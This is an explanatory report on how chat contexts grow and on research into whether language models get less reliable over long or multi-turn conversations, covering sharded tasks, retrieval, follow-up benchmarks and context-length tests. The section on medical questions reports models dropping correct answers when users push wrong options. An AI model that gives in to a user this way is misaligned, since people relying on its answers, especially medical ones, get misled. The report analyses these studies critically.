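# Conversation length, token budgets and the reliability of chat models

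## How does a chat fill a model's context, and what does reliability mean?

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation, which can run to hundreds of messages. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Some users complain that the answers get worse as a conversation goes on. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes online complaints about replies that become "less precise, more repetitive, and sometimes subtly wrong", along with advice to start over after three to five responses.

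Such complaints don't show what causes the problem. As a chat gets longer, several things about the model's input change at once, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what that input contains.

### What the model receives

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. The guide *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026) from AI Toolbox, which sells browser extensions for chat products, cites OpenAI's rule of thumb that a token of English text is about four characters or three quarters of a word. Code and heavily punctuated text need more tokens for the same number of words.

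A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A system prompt usually comes before the first turn. It contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service, including the model's role, the rules it should follow and the tools it may use.

The model keeps no memory between replies. OpenAI tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless", so nothing from one request is available in the next unless it is sent again. With every new message, the service therefore sends the model the system prompt, the conversation history (the earlier user messages and the model's replies) and the new message. Developers who do not want to resend the history themselves can pass OpenAI an identifier for the previous response, and the company's server then reassembles it, but OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens as input.

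A chat model therefore appears to remember earlier parts of a conversation only because it has just reread them. This includes the text of its own replies, along with any mistakes in them.

A model's context is everything it is given when it writes a reply, including much that the user never typed. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, this includes the system prompt, every message, images, documents, tool results and tool definitions. It also includes reasoning text, the working that many current models write out before the answer. Anthropic's older models drop the reasoning from previous turns, while its newer ones keep it by default, so it continues to take up space. Consumer products add further material. ChatGPT can store facts about a user from earlier chats, and OpenAI's *Pricing* lists these memories, along with instructions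 on tools and personality, among the things that leave less room for the user's own words.

### The arithmetic of a long chat

Suppose that a service has a system prompt of 2,000 tokens, that every question takes 100 tokens and every answer 400. At the first turn the model receives 2,100 tokens. Each later turn adds the previous answer and a new question, 500 tokens in all. The context at turn n is therefore

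2,000 + 100n + 400(n − 1) = 1,600 + 500n tokens.

This is linear growth: every turn adds the same amount. The total that the model has read since the chat began grows faster, because each turn means reading everything before it once more. Adding up the contexts of the first N turns gives

250N² + 1,850N tokens,

and for long chats the squared term dominates.

| Turn | Context at this turn (tokens) | Input read since the start (tokens) |
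|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 6,600 | 43,500 |
| 50 | 26,600 | 717,500 |
| 100 | 51,600 | 2,685,000 |
| 200 | 101,600 | 10,370,000 |

After 100 turns, the user has typed 10,000 tokens and the model has processed a running total of about 2.69 million. Between turn 100 and turn 200, the context roughly doubles and the running total nearly quadruples.

Input also grows over the course of real chats, though less regularly. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Tokens usage on Response API with previous message*, a participant posted the counts for a nine-turn conversation in which each new message was 140 tokens long. The input rose by about 1,000 tokens a turn, from 148 at the first to 8,373 at the ninth. The nine turns used 37,379 input tokens in total, of which 1,260 were new questions.

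Files and reasoning text can add many tokens to the context. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a 50-page report takes up roughly 20,000. If the user of the imaginary service attaches one to the first message, it adds 20,000 tokens to every context and two million to the total over a hundred turns. If the service also keeps 1,000 tokens of reasoning with each answer, the context at turn 100 grows by another 99,000.

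Providers use prompt caching to avoid some of this repeated processing. When a request opens with the same text as a recent one, the server can reuse the intermediate results it has already computed for that text and process only what is new. This works well for chats because each request repeats the last one and adds a little at the end. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can cut the waiting time before the first token by up to 80% and the cost of input by up to 90%.

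In early December 2026, OpenAI's *Compare models* priced input for the company's most capable model at $8.00 per million tokens, cached input at $0.40 and text entering the cache at $10.00. Without caching, the input for the hundred-turn chat would cost $21.48. If all of the earlier text were cached for every request, the input would cost about $1.57, slightly less than the $1.60 for the answers. This saving depends on leaving the history unchanged. OpenAI warns that replacing earlier content with a shorter version can prevent cache reuse from the first changed token onward.

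Caching makes a chat cheaper and faster, but it doesn't shorten the context. As the model produces each new token, it still has to weigh that token's relation to the earlier ones, no matter when the server computed their intermediate results. Anthropic notes that cached text still occupies the context window. There is no reason to expect a cached chat to give better answers.

### Advertised, actual and useful length

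The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model or product accepts as context. It has to hold the reply as well as the input, so the maximum input is smaller than the window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the model of that name but a maximum input of 922,000, which leaves 128,000 tokens for the longest possible reply.

These figures are for developers who call the model directly. People who use the same model in a chat product often get less. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, has a window of one million tokens for developers, but Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens in ordinary chat and 200,000 in Claude Cowork, another of the company's products. The newest model on that list, Claude Fable 5.2, has the full one million tokens in each product. ChatGPT's windows were still much smaller than those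 for developers in September 2026, when AI Toolbox reported, from OpenAI's plan table, 54,000 tokens for quick answers on the Plus plan and 256,000 for the slower reasoning models.

The free plan has an even smaller window, and OpenAI's published figures for it differ. In June 2026 its pricing page listed a total window of 27,000 tokens for quick answers, with about 12 pages available for the user's input. At 500 words a page, that is about 8,000 tokens, less than a third of the window. *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from the same month, put the free window at 16,000 tokens. The two figures may measure different things, but users had little way of knowing which to plan by. Users of Google's Gemini app have made similar complaints about the window they actually get.

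Counting the reply, the imaginary chat above would fill a 27,000-token window at turn 50, a 54,000-token window at turn 104, and a million-token window at turn 1,996. Longer messages fill the window sooner, which is why OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* tells users who find their chat "full" that there is no fixed number of messages per conversation. At the limit, some products stop the chat, some drop the oldest messages, and some replace them with a summary. Whoever runs the service can also set a token budget, a lower limit on how much context a reply may use.

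A context window limits how much the system will accept. None of these numbers shows how long a context can get before the answers get worse. Anthropic, which sells million-token windows, writes that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect known as "context rot", and that more context is not automatically better. It gives no threshold for this effect. The useful length has to be found by experiment, and there is little reason to expect it to be the same for looking up a name as for combining twenty scattered facts.

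### Measuring reliability

In everyday speech, a reliable model is one that is usually right, but a more exact definition is useful for long conversations. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation can end in a good answer on one run and a bad answer on another. A single run is therefore little evidence of reliability, and even an average over many runs doesn't show how much the answers vary, which matters to a person who gets only one.

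Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, introduced a set of measures for this purpose, in experiments where a simulated user reveals a task piece by piece. They ran every task ten times per model and setting, and scored each run from 0 to 100. For the scores S₁ to S_N from N runs of one task, they define:

- average performance = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
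- unreliability = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Only the best tenth of runs score above the 90th percentile, so aptitude measures what the model can do when things go well. Unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. When Laban and Hayashi use reliability as a number, it is 100 minus unreliability. They compute each measure separately for each task and then average over tasks, which keeps differences in difficulty between tasks from being counted as unreliability.

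Two invented models show what the average conceals:

| | Scores in ten runs of one task | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65, 65, 68, 69, 70, 70, 71, 72, 75, 75 | 70 | 75 | 10 |
| Model B | 30, 30, 55, 65, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 95 | 70 | 95 | 65 |

The two models would tie on a leaderboard that ranks them by average score. Model B is more capable, and a developer who can run it several times and check the results might well prefer it. But someone in a chat normally sees only one run, which will be mediocre if they use model A. If they use model B, it may be excellent, but two times out of ten it will be poor.

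The same reasoning applies to a decline. If a model's average falls from 90 to 60 when a task moves into a longer conversation, the model may have lost the ability to do the task well, or it may still do as well on good runs but fail more often. These two problems would presumably need different remedies.

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an unreliability of zero, so the figure means little without the aptitude score. The measure is also coarse on tasks where a run scores either 100 (right) or 0 (wrong), as in four of the six that Laban and Hayashi used. With ten runs and the usual way of interpolating percentiles, a task that the model solves anywhere from two to eight times gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. At nine successes, unreliability drops to 10. Averaged over many such tasks, unreliability comes close to the share of tasks that the model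 sometimes solves and sometimes fails, which is not quite the gradual loss of quality that the word might suggest.

### Three things that grow together

At turn 100 of the imaginary chat, the context holds 51,600 tokens, including the text of 99 completed turns. The model's own earlier answers take up 39,600 tokens, about 77% of the total. If the hundredth answer is worse than the first, the cause could be the length of the context, the number of turns, or the amount of the model's own text in it.

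The number of tokens may matter by itself, because the relevant sentence is harder to find in a longer text. The number of turns may matter because information arrives in pieces. A model may have to combine a requirement from turn 3, a correction from turn 40 and an exception from turn 80, and it can get this wrong even in a short context. Finally, the content of the model's earlier replies may do damage. Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, fabrications and habits of style that pass from those replies into later ones.

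In an ordinary chat, the context length, the number of turns and the amount of text from the model's earlier replies grow together, but they don't have to. A user who pastes a 50,000-token contract into the first message creates a long context with a single turn and no earlier replies. A guessing game with one-word answers can run for a hundred turns in a few hundred tokens, not counting the system prompt.

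Experiments can separate the effects of the number of turns, the length of the context and the model's own earlier text, but rarely with a single change. Huang and colleagues replaced all earlier replies with a short placeholder and left the user's messages in place. This removes the model's own text and keeps the number of turns constant, but it also makes the context much shorter, so either the missing replies or the shorter context could explain an improvement. Isolating the effect of the replies would require replacing them with harmless text of equal length.

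## Do chat models get worse on later turns?

A fair test of whether chat models get worse on later turns needs the same task in two forms, once in a single message and once spread over several turns. Comparing a model's scores on earlier and later turns of real chats isn't a fair test, because the questions are different. For example, a patient's third question may be harder than the first because the doctor has already dealt with the easy part.

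### The same task in one message or several

Laban and Hayashi built their experiments around such pairs. They took instructions from existing benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with an agreed way of scoring, and split each one into "shards", short messages that together carry the information of the original. One example is a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the pupil has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. The sharded version has five messages:

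1. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

Eight snowballs melt every hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and Jay needs five hours. A model that answers after the fourth message will probably say three hours, which is wrong but fits everything the user has said so far.

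A language model proposed how to split each instruction into shards, and Laban and Hayashi checked that no information was lost. They ran every instruction ten times in its original form, ten times as a list of shards and ten times with the list shuffled. If either list scored below 80% of the original, they dropped the instruction. They read the rest and edited them where necessary.

This produced 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks: writing a Python function, writing a database query, calling software tools, solving an arithmetic problem, captioning a table, and summarising about twenty documents with citations.

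In most of these tasks, a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and rewording it lightly. If the tested model asks how fast Jay works, the simulated user can reply with the third shard. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. The conversation ends when it gives a right answer or the shards run out. In a manual check of several hundred conversations, simulation errors disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%.

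The main experiment has three conditions:

- **Full:** the model gets the original instruction in one message.
- **Concatenated:** the model gets all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- **Sharded:** the model gets the shards one turn at a time.

The concatenated condition tests whether clumsy rewording alone explains the poor results on the sharded version. If it does, models should do just as badly when they get all the reworded pieces at once.

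Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, from small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, in more than 200,000 conversations. Every model scored lower on every task when the instructions were split across several turns (sharded) than when they were given in full in one turn. Sharded scores were on average 39% lower relative to the corresponding full scores, with losses ranging from about 34% for Llama 4 Scout to about 50% for OLMo 2, a small open model. Reasoning models did no better than the others. When the pieces were given together in one turn (concatenated), scores averaged 95.1% of full scores.

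The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, show how much the size of the fall depends on the task:

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Tool calls | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table caption | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summary | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

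The decline was mostly in consistency. Averaged over the 15 models, aptitude fell by about 15% between the full and sharded conditions, while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to about 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aptitude, its score on good runs, fell from 83 to 71, while its 10th percentile score fell from 70 to 20.

The models could still solve most of the sharded tasks some of the time, but this does not mean they kept nearly all of their ability. On the four tasks with all-or-nothing scores, a large fall in the chance of success can barely change measured aptitude and show up as unreliability instead.

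The scoring also favours the sharded condition, where a model can try an answer at every turn and is scored on its best attempt. In the other two conditions it has only one attempt.

### Scattered information in short chats

All of these conversations took fewer than 20,000 tokens, and outside the summarisation task they typically stayed within 8,000. Most instructions had between three and five shards. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens after a hundred turns, and a full context window can't explain its results.

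Laban and Hayashi also tested how finely they had to split an instruction before models became less reliable. They split each of 31 instructions into versions with two to eight shards, keeping the information the same, and ran every version on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the whole instruction in one message, 49 with two shards, and between 62 and 71 with four or more. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability rose from 32 to 45 with two shards and 65 with three, then settled between 53 and 59.

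Two turns are therefore enough to produce the effect. Laban and Hayashi conclude that how finely an instruction is split makes no major difference to users, although for GPT-4o a finer split added a good deal to the first jump. They had chosen instructions complex enough to yield eight shards, so even the two-shard versions were harder than a typical task in the main experiment. The effect might be smaller for a simpler request split in two.

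A seventh task, translating a ten-sentence German document into English, helps show what kind of conversation causes trouble. In the sharded version, the user supplied two more sentences at each turn and asked for a translation of everything so far. GPT-4o scored 35.9 with the full document and 40.9 with the sharded version, and GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1. Neither got worse, although the chat ran to five turns and the model's earlier translations stayed in the context. A translator can add new sentences without changing the old ones, whereas the last message in the snowball problem changes the answer.

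Models probably do badly because they have to put an answer together from scattered pieces and revise it as each new piece arrives, rather than because the conversation has several turns. But the sharded condition both scatters the information and leaves the model's own premature answers in the context, and the main comparison cannot separate these two effects.

Answering too early may lower scores. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and differences between the problems may explain some of it, since models may guess early when a problem looks complete too soon. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer in the sharded condition than in the full one. In the summarisation task, models also cited documents unevenly.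 By the eighth turn, 20% of their citations went to documents from the latest turn and 8% each to those from the second and third.

Two simple remedies did little. The first was to lower the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. This worked well in the full condition, where GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8. In the sharded condition it fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about 50. With the simulated user's temperature also at zero, both models still had an unreliability of about 30. Even at zero the output is not perfectly repeatable, and Laban and Hayashi suggest that a one-token difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

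The second was a sentence in the system prompt telling the model that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. This raised GPT-4o's average across four tasks from 59.1 to 60.2. The Python score rose by nearly seven points, but the tool-calling score fell by six.

It is uncertain how often real users behave like the simulated one. Laban and Hayashi cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2025) in which people tried to give a complete instruction through a chat and left something out about two times in three. They think their results probably understate the problem, since real users also change their minds, misuse terms and give up. But the results could also overstate it, because the simulated user rarely objects to a wrong answer and usually just supplies the next fact. A person who reads "three hours" and knows about the melting might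 well protest, which would give the model a clearer signal to start again.

### Newer models

The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, gave the study one of its two outstanding paper awards for 2026. The award committee praised the experimental design and acknowledged concerns about "the use of dated models", but considered the conclusions still relevant to the best current models (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

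Laban and his team have since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The loss on the same six tasks shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's February 2026 news item *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The largest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

The progress may be smaller than that, because The Decoder describes the new test as a comparison between sharded and concatenated instructions, whereas the 39% loss came from comparing sharded with full instructions. Compared with concatenated instructions, the original loss was roughly 36%. The article's headline gives 33% as an upper limit, while its text gives it as the overall figure. The Decoder cites no paper for the new results and does not report the number of runs, so they are much weaker evidence than the original experiment. They still make it unlikely that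 the effect disappeared with the GPT-5 generation.

### Questions that need a search

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran a larger experiment with some newer models, found a smaller loss and traced much of it to another cause. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component, the retriever, looks up passages and adds them to the context before the model answers. They took 750 questions that require joining two or more facts, such as who founded the company that made a certain film, and split them into shards in much the same way. The experiment covered 1.5 million simulated conversations, with ten models tested on seven retrieval methods and without retrieval. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 using F1, which measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.

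Without retrieval, the average score fell from 23.0 for the full question to 19.0 for the sharded one, a relative loss of 17%. With retrieval, it fell by 5.1 points, or 11.7%, when the search query contained all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it contained only the latest message. With all the messages in the query, unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7, while aptitude dropped by only 1.9 points. The effect is in the same direction as in the earlier study but much smaller.

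The concatenated condition gave a different result with retrieval. Averaged over the seven retrieval methods, replacing the full question with a list of shards lowered scores by about 5.8 points. Spreading the shards over several turns then raised scores by about 0.6, so the average loss came entirely from the rewording. BM25, a classic method that matches keywords, lost the most from the rewording, 11.7 points, but regained 5.2 over the turns because each turn brought another search that could find a passage the first had missed. Methods that first use a language model to pick out the names and keywords in a query lost far less from the rewording.

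The extra searches may mask a drop in performance from spreading a question over several turns. Without retrieval, the sharded score was 1.5 points below the concatenated one. When full and sharded conversations had both found all the supporting passages, the sharded ones still scored 11.6 points lower. Handa and Azad attribute this to a failure to combine evidence from different turns, but their setup allows a simpler explanation. At each turn the model receives the conversation so far and the passages from the current search, but not those from earlier searches, so at turn 4 it may no longer have a passage it needs from turn 2.

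Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, lost only 0.7 points on average, though its unreliability nearly doubled. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the highest scores in both conditions, lost 5.4. So a large loss is not inevitable, and a model's score on complete questions is a poor guide to how much it loses on scattered ones.

### Wrong suggestions from the user

Every message in a sharded task is true and useful, but real users also propose wrong answers. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of these proposals by splitting multiple-choice questions from three medical test sets into several turns. In the ordinary version, the model sees all the options and picks one. In the conversational version, it first chooses between the right answer and one wrong option. If it chooses correctly, the user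 offers another wrong option and asks whether to stick or switch. This repeats until the wrong options run out or the model switches, which counts as a failure.

The later steps are no harder than the original question, since the options are the same and each step involves only two of them. A model that consistently ranks the right answer first would score equally well on both versions. But the 17 models' average score fell on all three test sets, from 57.4% to 41.0% on the one drawn from the United States medical licensing exam and by 13.5 and 17.3 points on the other two.

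Three Qwen 3 models account for much of this decline. Without them, the average fall on the licensing questions is about 7.6 points instead of 16.4. Qwen 3 32B went from 70.2% to 5.9% on those questions, and all three models ended at about 13% on the two other test sets. Choosing by coin toss at each turn would leave 12.5% after three turns and 6.25% after four, so these models may have been answering the stick-or-switch prompt almost at random.

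GPT-5.2, the newest model in the experiment, lost only 0.8, 2.3 and 2.5 points on the three test sets. Each set had 400 questions, so differences that small could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o lost between 5.5 and 16.8 points. The design also makes some loss likely for any model that sometimes gives in to a suggestion. A model with an independent 95% chance of resisting each suggestion would resist all three only 86% of the time, and the rules don't let it change back after giving in.

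Models were worse at sticking to the correct answer when it was "none of the above". In this variant, Guo and colleagues replaced the right option with "none of the above", and the user then suggested one wrong option after another. GPT-5.2 kept the correct answer to the end on 69.5% of the licensing questions and about 49% of those in each of the other two sets.

Guo and colleagues report these results as falls of 21 to 35 points for GPT-5.2. The final rates are usable, but the size of the falls isn't, because the baseline looks wrong. For every model, the single-message scores in their table for "none of the above" are identical to those in their table for right answers, yet their text describes several large models as close to or below chance at choosing "none of the above" in a single message.

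A further test measured whether models that abandon "none of the above" switch to right answers more readily than to wrong ones. After GPT-5.2 had rejected one wrong option, it accepted the right answer about 90% of the time when the user suggested it. When the user suggested another wrong option, it accepted in 4% of cases on the licensing questions and in about 20% on the other two sets. On a set of difficult published cases, GPT-4o accepted the right answer 94% of the time but also accepted a wrong one 53% of the time, so its agreement is rather weak evidence that the user is right. These exchanges lasted only a few turns, so the harm came from the user's suggestions and had little to do with the length of the chat.

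### Follow-up questions

In many chats, the user asks something, reads the answer and asks something else, without splitting a request across turns or making wrong suggestions. Two recent benchmarks measure accuracy in this kind of conversation, and in both, every model does worse on the follow-ups.

In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) used real conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer the public's questions. They gave five models the patients' messages from 238 threads in their original order, keeping each model's own earlier replies in the conversation. GPT-4o compared every answer with the physician's and graded it as correct (100), partly correct (50) or wrong (0).

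*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on requests that require online tools, such as finding out when a game takes place. Each of the 2,620 dialogues contains three requests. The first is deliberately vague, and a simulated user supplies the missing details if the model asks for them. The simulated user then writes two follow-ups based on the conversation so far. A language model judges whether each request has been fully resolved.

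The table gives the average grade for the medical questions and the percentage of requests resolved for the tool tasks. The two scales are not comparable.

| Test | Model | First request | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| | GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 |
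| | Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 |
| Tool tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

These falls could simply mean that follow-ups are harder, since the second and third requests are new questions. Munnangi and Savage tested another explanation, that a model's earlier mistakes lower its later scores. They replaced all of the model's previous replies with the physicians' actual replies and asked the follow-up again. If earlier mistakes were the cause, the scores should have recovered. GPT-5's score on the third question instead dropped further, from 59.0 to 50.0, and the scores of GPT-4o and Llama also fell. Claude Haiku 4.5 regained only 3.6 of the 25 points it had lost, and Gemini's gain of 2.9 points was not statistically significant.

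Munnangi and Savage conclude that the difficulty of the questions is the main cause. This is plausible, but their test shows only that errors in the earlier replies are not the main cause. They attribute to difficulty all of the decline that remains after physicians' replies replace the models' own, but some of it could come from having to gather a patient's history from several messages. Measuring difficulty directly would require rewriting each follow-up as a complete question that a model could answer without the conversation. The physicians' replies were also shorter, averaging 62 words compared with 227 to 386 for the models', so the replacement may have removed useful explanations along with the errors.

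*ToolTurns* has no such control, and Gholami and colleagues say that their pattern doesn't isolate a harmful effect of conversation. Part of the pattern may come from the grading. The judge sees only the tool results for the current request, so when a model correctly reuses something it looked up earlier, the judge may treat the information as unsupported. This can happen only on follow-ups. GPT-OSS-120B also had a format problem, as in 56% of its dialogues it gave an answer as plain text without calling the function that marks a request as finished.

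In both benchmarks, most of the loss comes at the first follow-up. Claude Opus 4.8 loses 9.3 points there and regains 3.2 at the next request. GPT-5 loses 10.9 and then another 5.3, but averages 61.4 on the fourth to sixth questions, slightly above its score on the third, although only the longer threads go that far. The scores look more like a single drop from the opening request to a follow-up than equal harm from every additional turn.

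## Does a longer context lower accuracy by itself?

The sharded conversations were short, so we can learn little from them about the effect of length. To test length, an experimenter has to keep the question and the facts needed to answer it the same and add irrelevant text.

The best-known test of this kind is the "needle in a haystack", which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated document (the haystack) and asks the model about it. Recent models get nearly every question right, but the test is easy in one respect, because the question usually repeats words from the needle and the model can find the sentence by matching them.

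### Finding one sentence in a longer text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes harder versions of this test, which the company ran on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Chroma sells retrieval software, so a finding that models do worse with more text is good for its business. However, others can repeat the tests because Chroma published its code.

Chroma built one haystack from essays by the investor Paul Graham and another from scientific papers. For each haystack, it wrote a question and eight needles that answer it, some worded almost like the question and others more loosely. The essay question is about the best writing advice the user got from a college classmate. In one closely worded needle, the advice is to write every week.

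Chroma used embedding models to measure how close the wording was. These models turn a sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The needles for the essays scored between 0.445 and 0.775, where 1 is the maximum. Chroma tested each needle at eight text lengths and in 11 positions.

In short texts, the better models found even the needles whose wording only loosely matched the question. Accuracy fell as the texts got longer, and fell faster when the match was loose. The question and the needle stayed the same, so a harder question can't explain the decline. The loosely matched needles are probably more like real chats, since few users remember the exact words of something they typed fifty messages ago.

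The next test added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. One gave a professor's advice instead of a classmate's, another gave the classmate's worst advice, a third gave advice from a high school classmate, and a fourth gave advice the writer no longer thought was the best. A single distractor lowered accuracy even when the needle's wording was close to the question's. Four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the text. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer, while the GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer. Long chats contain many distractors like the fourth, such as a meeting time that the user has since changed.

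All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the haystacks than when it left them in their original order. This seems surprising, because a stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay than in a jumble. Chroma offers no mechanism for this result or for the general decline in accuracy. At the least, the kind of extra text matters as well as its length.

The position of the needle made no notable difference. By contrast, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) found that models used information better when it was at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle. That study tested older models on different tasks, so position may still matter when the model has to choose between many similar passages.

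### Old chats and repeated words

Chroma also used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Chroma dropped 38 questions as ambiguous or unanswerable and kept 306. In one condition the model got the whole history, on average about 113,000 tokens, and in the other it got only the parts needed for the answer, about 300 tokens.

Every model scored much higher with the extract. Reasoning modes raised the scores in both conditions but did not close the gap. One question was how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. Given the whole history, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the chat did not give the dates. The Claude models had the largest gap, and Chroma attributes much of it to replies like this one.

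The comparison resembles a real product more than the needle tests do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. A model given the full history has to find the relevant passages and then reason about them, while a model given the extract only has to reason, because people have already selected the right passages. Retrieval software would sometimes pick the wrong ones, so the gap is roughly an upper limit on what a service could gain by sending less history.

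In Chroma's last test, the model has to copy a text exactly, which requires no search. The text repeats one word, such as "apple", with a single different word, such as "apples", somewhere in it. The texts ran from 25 to 10,000 words. Chroma scored each copy by the number of single-character changes needed to turn it into the original, adjusted for length.

All the models got worse as the text grew. They placed the odd word correctly more often when it came early, and many repeated the common word until they hit the output limit. Starting at about 500 to 750 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced words that were not in the text. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B interrupted its answer with a statement that it needed a break and might go to the beach.

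In this test, the answer gets longer as the input does. A model copying a longer text has more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake becomes part of the text it continues from. The results therefore reflect answer length at least as much as context length, so they are of little use for judging a chat service that gives short answers to long histories. Chroma also excluded runs in which a model didn't attempt the task (2.89% of runs for Claude Opus 4 and 2.55% for GPT-4.1). Most of these occurred on longer texts, so counting them as failures would make the decline slightly steeper.

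### When the model can recite the facts

The needle results may be due to models failing to find the relevant sentence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy also falls when models do find it.

The experiments used short problems, each split into its evidence and its question, with irrelevant text between the two. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start, where it should be easiest to find. The four tasks were adding up three numbers from a list of 50, school arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and short programs. In one set of runs, the model had to recite the evidence and the question, and any deviation counted as failure. In separate runs, it had to solve the problem.

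With 30,000 tokens of context, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, about as many as without the filler. But its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower. On the sums, with about 7,000 tokens, Llama's score fell 59 points from 96, and the score of Mistral 7B, another small open model, fell 44 points from 68. Their recitation scores fell by only eight and two points, respectively.

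The filler was Paul Graham's essays, whose content could have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced it with blank spaces. In one example, 25,000 spaces separate the final question from a problem that sets x₁ to 100, x₂ to x₁ and x₃ to x₂ + 46. The model wrote that x₂ was 100 and then, a few lines later, that it could not work out x₃ because it did not have the value of x₂.

With 30,000 tokens of spaces in the context, Llama and Mistral lost at least seven points of accuracy on every task. Llama lost 48 points on the sums, and Mistral lost 30 on the arithmetic.

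A further experiment removed the distraction altogether. Du and colleagues masked the filler, which means that the model could not draw on it at all when processing the other tokens. The input was then the same as the short version, except that the question sat 30,000 positions further from the evidence. Scores still fell on every task:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
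|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School arithmetic | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Short programs | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

This is the strongest evidence that length alone can lower accuracy, but it comes from two small models and an artificial input. Training rarely if ever includes an empty gap of 30,000 positions. On the programs, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler and only 19.4 with spaces, even though masked filler can't distract the model, so the gap itself may have caused part of the 50-point loss.

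The recitation runs also support a weaker conclusion than the title suggests. The model can reproduce the evidence when asked, but this doesn't show that it used all of the evidence when solving the problem in separate runs.

Larger models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 7.0 points on the arithmetic, 1.0 on the multiple-choice questions and 3.1 on the programs. Gemini 2.0 lost between zero and four points on three of the tasks and gained 6.2 on the arithmetic. The paper's summary reports losses between 13.9% and 85% in tests of five models, but evidently only the small models had losses that large.

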